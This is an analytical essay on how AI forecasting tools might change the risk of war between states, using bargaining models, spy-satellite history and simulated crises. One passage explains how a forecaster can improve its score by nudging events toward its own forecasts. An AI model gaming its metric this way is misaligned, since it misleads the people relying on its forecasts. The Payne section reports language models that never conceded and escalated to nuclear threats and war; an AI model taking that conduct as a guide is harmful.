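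Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem. If leaders mobilise whenever the forecast chance of attack reaches 50%, no single forecast is correct, but the tool can give two: a 60% chance of attack if they do nothing and a 20% chance if they mobilise. Both forecasts remain true whatever the leaders decide. However, if leaders always mobilise, nobody can check the 60% directly.

Other evidence sometimes helps show whether an attack was really planned. If archives later show that the rival had ordered an attack and cancelled it when the defenders mobilised, the warning was probably right. But such evidence may take decades to appear, and troop movements alone don't settle the question, because a rival that was only bluffing would have a similar reason to move its troops.

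### Making a forecast come true

A forecaster can also improve its score by influencing the event. In the gradual example, the honest forecast is 40%, but a forecast of 42.5% has the best expected Brier score. The higher forecast prompts extra defensive steps, which lower the true chance of an attack to 38.75%. The forecast is then slightly too high, but its expected score is better because the lower chance makes the outcome a little easier to predict.

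The improvement here is tiny, from 0.2400 to 0.2388, but it can be much larger. Perdomo gives an artificial example in which the chance of an event is always within one percentage point of the forecast. A tool that keeps its forecasts close to 50% can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have a Brier score of about 0.25, while one that always forecasts 0% makes the event very rare and scores 0.01. Simple retraining doesn't select for forecasts that make events easier to predict, but rewarding a tool for its accuracy after people have acted on its forecasts might.

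The philosopher Carissa Véliz, a critic of prediction, argues that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Harford adds that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that powerful companies control the systems that make them. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* gives prison as the extreme case, since a prisoner's whereabouts are easy to predict. It also links ancient Rome's obsession with divination to the fall of the Republic, but a correlation in one society is weak evidence that belief in predictions undermines democracy.

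Véliz's argument is strongest against claims of certainty. A forecaster can do much better than chance without controlling the events it forecasts, as the bots that forecast elections and oil prices for Metaculus do. But a great power's forecast about a small state is partly a forecast of its own policy. If the great power predicts that a government will fall within a year, it can withdraw its loans to that government. Investors who hear the prediction may sell the country's bonds, which would also help bring the government down.

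A state like this could build an excellent forecasting record that another state couldn't match by buying the same tool. Its success would come from money and influence it already had, so its advantage wouldn't count as a power gap caused by forecasting. Analysts could tell whether the record reflected forecasting skill or influence by scoring the tool separately on events the state could influence and events it couldn't.

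## Whether unequal forecasting makes war more or less likely

In the earlier bargaining example, a perfect forecasting tool prevented every war, and the side without it ended up with a smaller share of the prize. If real disputes worked the same way, unequal forecasting would prevent war but disadvantage the side with weaker forecasting. But wars in that example happened only because A didn't know what fighting would cost B. Real wars have other causes, and forecasting could make some of them worse.

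### How forecasting could prevent wars

A state may be unsure of its own interests as well as its rival's. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which two states keep escalating until one backs down or a disaster, such as nuclear war, hits both. Neither state knows exactly what winning would be worth to it. Sorokin and Winter prove that if two similar states both get more accurate estimates of their own stakes, the crisis is more likely to end peacefully. A state that learns it has little to gain backs down sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The early concessions matter more because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives in.

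For example, suppose backing down is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and winning is worth an extra amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If both states know only that this amount averages 1, the model gives a 33% chance of disaster. If each state learns its own exact amount, the chance falls to 21%.

When two states start out alike, a small improvement in only one state's estimates still reduces the chance of disaster about half as much as an improvement in both, but when they start out different, it can make disaster more likely. Once one state has a better tool, the two are no longer alike, so further improvements to that tool could either raise or lower the chance of disaster.

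Forecasting could also prevent wars by making surprise attacks less rewarding. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when the advantage of attacking first is too large for peace. Suppose war would destroy 20% of a prize worth 1, and whichever state attacks first has a 65% chance of winning what is left. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each state. Since the prize is worth only 1, they can't both get 0.52, so under any split at least one of them would rather attack. If early warning cuts the first attacker's chance to 60%, attacking first is worth only 0.48, and an equal split gives each state more than attacking would.

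A tool that helped an attacker find its opponent's weaknesses would have the opposite effect. Suppose it raised one state's chance of winning to 70% if that state attacked first, while the other's chance of winning by attacking first stayed at 60%. The two states would then want shares of at least 0.56 and 0.48, which add up to more than 1, so no split would satisfy both.

*AI prediction services and risks of war* predicts that forecasting will favour defenders for the next 5 to 15 years. Its author admits that her evidence may be biased, because states publicise warning systems to deter enemies and hide tools meant for attack.

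The same essay argues that AI could make agreements cheaper to monitor. States that distrusted each other could sign a short agreement, check the results and renegotiate. A suspect state that others might exclude today could join on poor terms and earn better ones by complying. However, international institutions are slow to change, and each government might trust only its own tool to identify who had cheated. The essay compares this to how pandemic models became politicised.

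### What happened when states got spy satellites

Satellites gave some states a much better view of their rivals, so their history is the closest thing to a test of whether unequal forecasting affects the risk of war. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 to see whether having reconnaissance satellites was linked to military disputes with many casualties. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the possible attacker or the possible target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

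In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, the two researchers say the result held when they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But states that could build spy satellites were unusual in many other ways, which may explain part of the pattern.

Early and Gartzke think satellites prevent wars partly because everyone knows about them. A spy who finds a weakness in a rival's defences has to keep the discovery secret, or the rival will fix the weakness. The spy's government is then tempted to attack before that happens. Satellites keep working even when the target knows they are overhead. Both sides can see that the satellites' owner has an advantage, so the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting. If this is right, satellites reduced the number of wars and widened the power gap at the same time.

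A forecasting tool would resemble a satellite in this respect only if its owner let others know about it, and a state with such a tool often has good reason to hide it. If a hidden tool predicted which part of the border a rival would leave unguarded, it would create the same temptation as the spy's secret.

Satellites also show what a state is doing but not why. Gartzke and Early made this point in Good Authority shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They thought the loss of surprise might make Putin hesitate, since he would need a very large force to win without it. He invaded anyway. One war doesn't overturn a pattern across sixty years, but forecasting would have to predict a state's intentions, which satellites couldn't show, and those predictions can't be checked against photographs.

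Satellite images became useful even to states without their own satellites. A limited test in the same research suggested that commercial imagery, widely available since about 2000, also reduced the risk of attack. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Gartzke and Early pointed out that Ukrainian soldiers could see where Russia was preparing to strike. Selling or sharing forecasts might similarly protect states that lack their own forecasting systems, if those states believed the forecasts.

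### Attacking before the gap opens

Suppose B is about as strong as A today but expects A to be much stronger in a few years. A could promise not to use its new strength against B, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless once A was dominant. B may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

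Powell works out how large the shift has to be. If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the expected rise in A's chance of winning a war and *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Neither state is misinformed in this model, so better forecasts wouldn't prevent the war.

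Few forecasting tools would change the odds of a war that much, and one that predicted only B's reservation point wouldn't change them at all. Even a perfect tool of this kind leaves B with as much as it would get by fighting, so B has no reason to start a general war over it, though it does have a reason to get rid of the tool.

In the bargaining example, B loses an average of 0.078 per dispute because of A's perfect tool. Suppose B can disable the tool permanently with a cyberattack, at a loss to itself of 0.2. The attack saves B 0.156 over two disputes and 0.234 over three, so B comes out ahead by the third. Both states would do better to make a deal. A gains 0.144 per dispute from the tool, so it could make up B's whole loss and still be 0.066 better off. But A might stop compensating B once B had given up its chance to attack, which is the problem Powell describes.

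The calculation assumes that the attack always works and that A doesn't retaliate. In practice, B would first have to find out that A had the tool, then destroy every copy and stop A from building another. Software is easy to copy. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, it would take six disputes, on average, for B to break even. B could easily lose more from retaliation than it had hoped to save by attacking.

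*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a related objection, that the standard account of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If A still had its programmers and its data after the attack, B would soon be in the same position again.

B might also close the gap without an attack, by buying a similar tool or downloading an open model. If the chance that it does so between one dispute and the next is above 39%, B's expected savings never reach 0.2, however many disputes follow. Open models trail the best systems by months, while serious disputes between the same two states are usually years apart, so B could probably narrow the gap before the next one.

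Most warnings about preventive attacks concern much more powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that some leaders might attack to prevent a rival from using AI to gain complete control over them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But it gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, including that leaders with no experience of such a system would probably dismiss it as science fiction.

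A state that doesn't expect to fall behind has no motive for a preventive war, but it might acquire one if a forecasting tool it trusted predicted its decline. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could reassure rivals who feared it would use AI to dominate them. It concludes that rivals would be much easier to reassure if they were unsure what would happen than if they were confident that the worst would happen. Better long-range forecasts could therefore make some rivals harder to reassure.

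### When a forecast pushes a state towards war

Knowing more about a rival can also reveal that no acceptable deal exists. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, a senior Foreign Office official thought Hitler might want to expand further east but wasn't certain. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

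Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of Hitler's aims. An accurate forecast in 1938 might have led to war sooner, though an earlier war wouldn't necessarily have been worse for Britain.

A warning can also tempt a state to strike first. Suppose a rival plans an attack in 10 of every 1,000 crises, and a forecasting tool catches 9 of these but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 990, or about 20 times. A state that attacked after every warning would fight about 30 wars instead of 10, about 20 of them against a rival that had not planned to attack. If the state only put its forces on alert, the tool might prevent some of the original 10 wars. The danger of a warning system therefore depends heavily on what a government plans to do when it gets a warning.

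Leaders may also go to war because they are too confident of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such misjudgements could be especially likely in a crisis, when leaders would have little time to deal with huge amounts of AI-generated data. A state that usually had better forecasts than its rivals might be slower to suspect that its forecast of victory was wrong.

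### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well language models predict an opponent in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, each player predicted the other's next action, and then both acted at the same time. Payne scored the actions on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war).

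| Model | Average error | Predictions within 50 points | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 4 of 12 |

The more accurate forecasters won more games, but three models are too few to show that accuracy was the reason. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one.

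GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had unlimited time but much more aggressive as a deadline approached, and its opponents were slow to foresee this. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. It took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakness and predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic attack and won.

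In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might hide a real attack, but predicted only another threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini's error was partly bad luck, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and the simulation's random accidents turned it into an attack. Still, a low average error was little protection when the opponent's situation changed, and a government relying on such a tool could be surprised in the same way.

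The games are weak evidence about whether forecasting leads to war. No model made a concession, even when losing, so peaceful bargaining had little chance. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted, but Payne had told them in the instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simpler game in which two models repeatedly chose whether to attack. War broke out in 65% of games, and in 42.5% when the models could message each other. Nearly all of these wars began in the first round, before either model could learn from the other's past behaviour. The experiment is therefore better evidence about communication than about forecasting.

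### When both states have good tools

Two states with good forecasting tools can usually still reach a deal when their forecasts differ somewhat. Suppose A's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the value of the disputed prize, and B's would equal 20%. A's tool gives A a 75% chance of winning the war, while B's tool gives A only 40%. A then wants at least 65% of the prize and B wants at least 40%, which adds up to more than the whole prize. No deal will satisfy both if A's tool rates A's chances higher than B's tool does by more than the combined losses, which here are 30 percentage points.

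Two states' forecasting tools may disagree because each uses its own government's secrets. For example, only state A's tool may have data on A's new missile. A could publish its forecast to persuade state B to back down, but B would suspect A of inflating it.

If two states' forecasting tools agree about who would win a war today, the states can usually find a deal. Agreement about the future can be more dangerous, because if both tools predict that state A will be far stronger in five years, state B has a motive to attack now and A has a reason to expect an attack.

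A neutral forecaster might settle a disagreement about who would win a war. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that states don't show each other their weapons because one of them might use what it learned to win the war instead of making a deal. The paper describes a hypothetical in which generals could inspect each other's bases and negotiate, and their memory of what they had seen could then be restricted.

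Software might do something similar. Both states would give their secret data to a system that published only A's chance of winning, and observers from both sides would watch the operators erase the data. But each state could exaggerate its strength by entering weapons it didn't have. The result could also reveal secrets. If B had expected A's chance to be 50% and the system published 70%, B would suspect that A had a hidden advantage.

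B would have good reason to refuse if the system also published B's reservation point, because A could then demand everything above it. The system could instead keep that figure secret and propose a split. In the bargaining example, a split that gave A 60% of the bargaining range would be worth an average of 0.68 to A and 0.32 to B, and both would do better than the 0.656 and 0.278 they average without any tool. But if A already had a perfect tool of its own, it would average 0.80 and would have no reason to agree. States may therefore find it easier to set up a neutral forecaster before either has a large lead.

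### Three possible worlds

The essay series that includes *AI prediction services and risks of war* ends by imagining three worlds. In one, a single state has the best forecasting tools and uses them to watch the whole world and stop threats early. Other governments mostly give way, so there is little war, but the power gap is the largest of the three. The sketch begins after one state has won, so it leaves out the period when rivals would have had the strongest motive to attack.

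In another scenario, several great powers have the best forecasting tools and form rival blocs. Members of a bloc share data and military intelligence, and its leading power can threaten to exclude small states that disobey. Trust grows within each bloc, but the blocs remain suspicious of each other.

In the remaining world, nearly everyone has good forecasting tools. Citizens can predict how a policy would affect them, and states rely less on permanent alliances and more on flexible agreements. International trade grows. But the change could cause turmoil in democracies at first, which would give authoritarian states a temporary advantage.

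The author offers these worlds as consistent scenarios and doesn't say how likely each one is. She doubts the effects will be dramatic, and expects cooperation to become gradually easier and war less attractive by comparison. She also leaves out worlds in which only technology companies have the best tools. That omission matters more now because companies built the leading forecasting systems of 2026.

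### Leaders who gain from war

A reader of *AI prediction services and risks of war* objected that leaders sometimes benefit from wars that harm their countries. A dictator might start a war to suppress opposition at home, and even a defeat could rally people behind him. A correct AI forecast of defeat might therefore not change his decision. The author largely agreed.

Powell's article includes a model of a ruling faction that gains from victory. Suppose its country has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the prize. The faction keeps 80% of the country's share if it stays in office and 20% if it loses office. In peacetime it has a 50% chance of staying in office, so on average it keeps half of the country's share. Winning a war would raise its chance of staying to 90%.

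War is worth 0.54 to the country as a whole. The other state expects 0.36 from fighting, so it would concede up to 0.64 to avoid a war, and the country would be better off with that deal. But war is worth about 0.40 to the ruling faction, and a peaceful settlement would have to give the country about 0.80 for the faction to get as much. The other state won't concede that much, so the two states fight even though both governments have perfect forecasts.

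Forecasting could make wars that benefit only a country's leaders more common if leaders used it to find out which ones would help them stay in office. It could also make them rarer if voters had good forecasts of the harm a war would do. *AI prediction services and risks of war* leaves both possibilities open, since the same tools could help citizens recognize a leader's false claims or help the leader manipulate them. A government that kept its best forecasts from its citizens would find it easier to start such a war.
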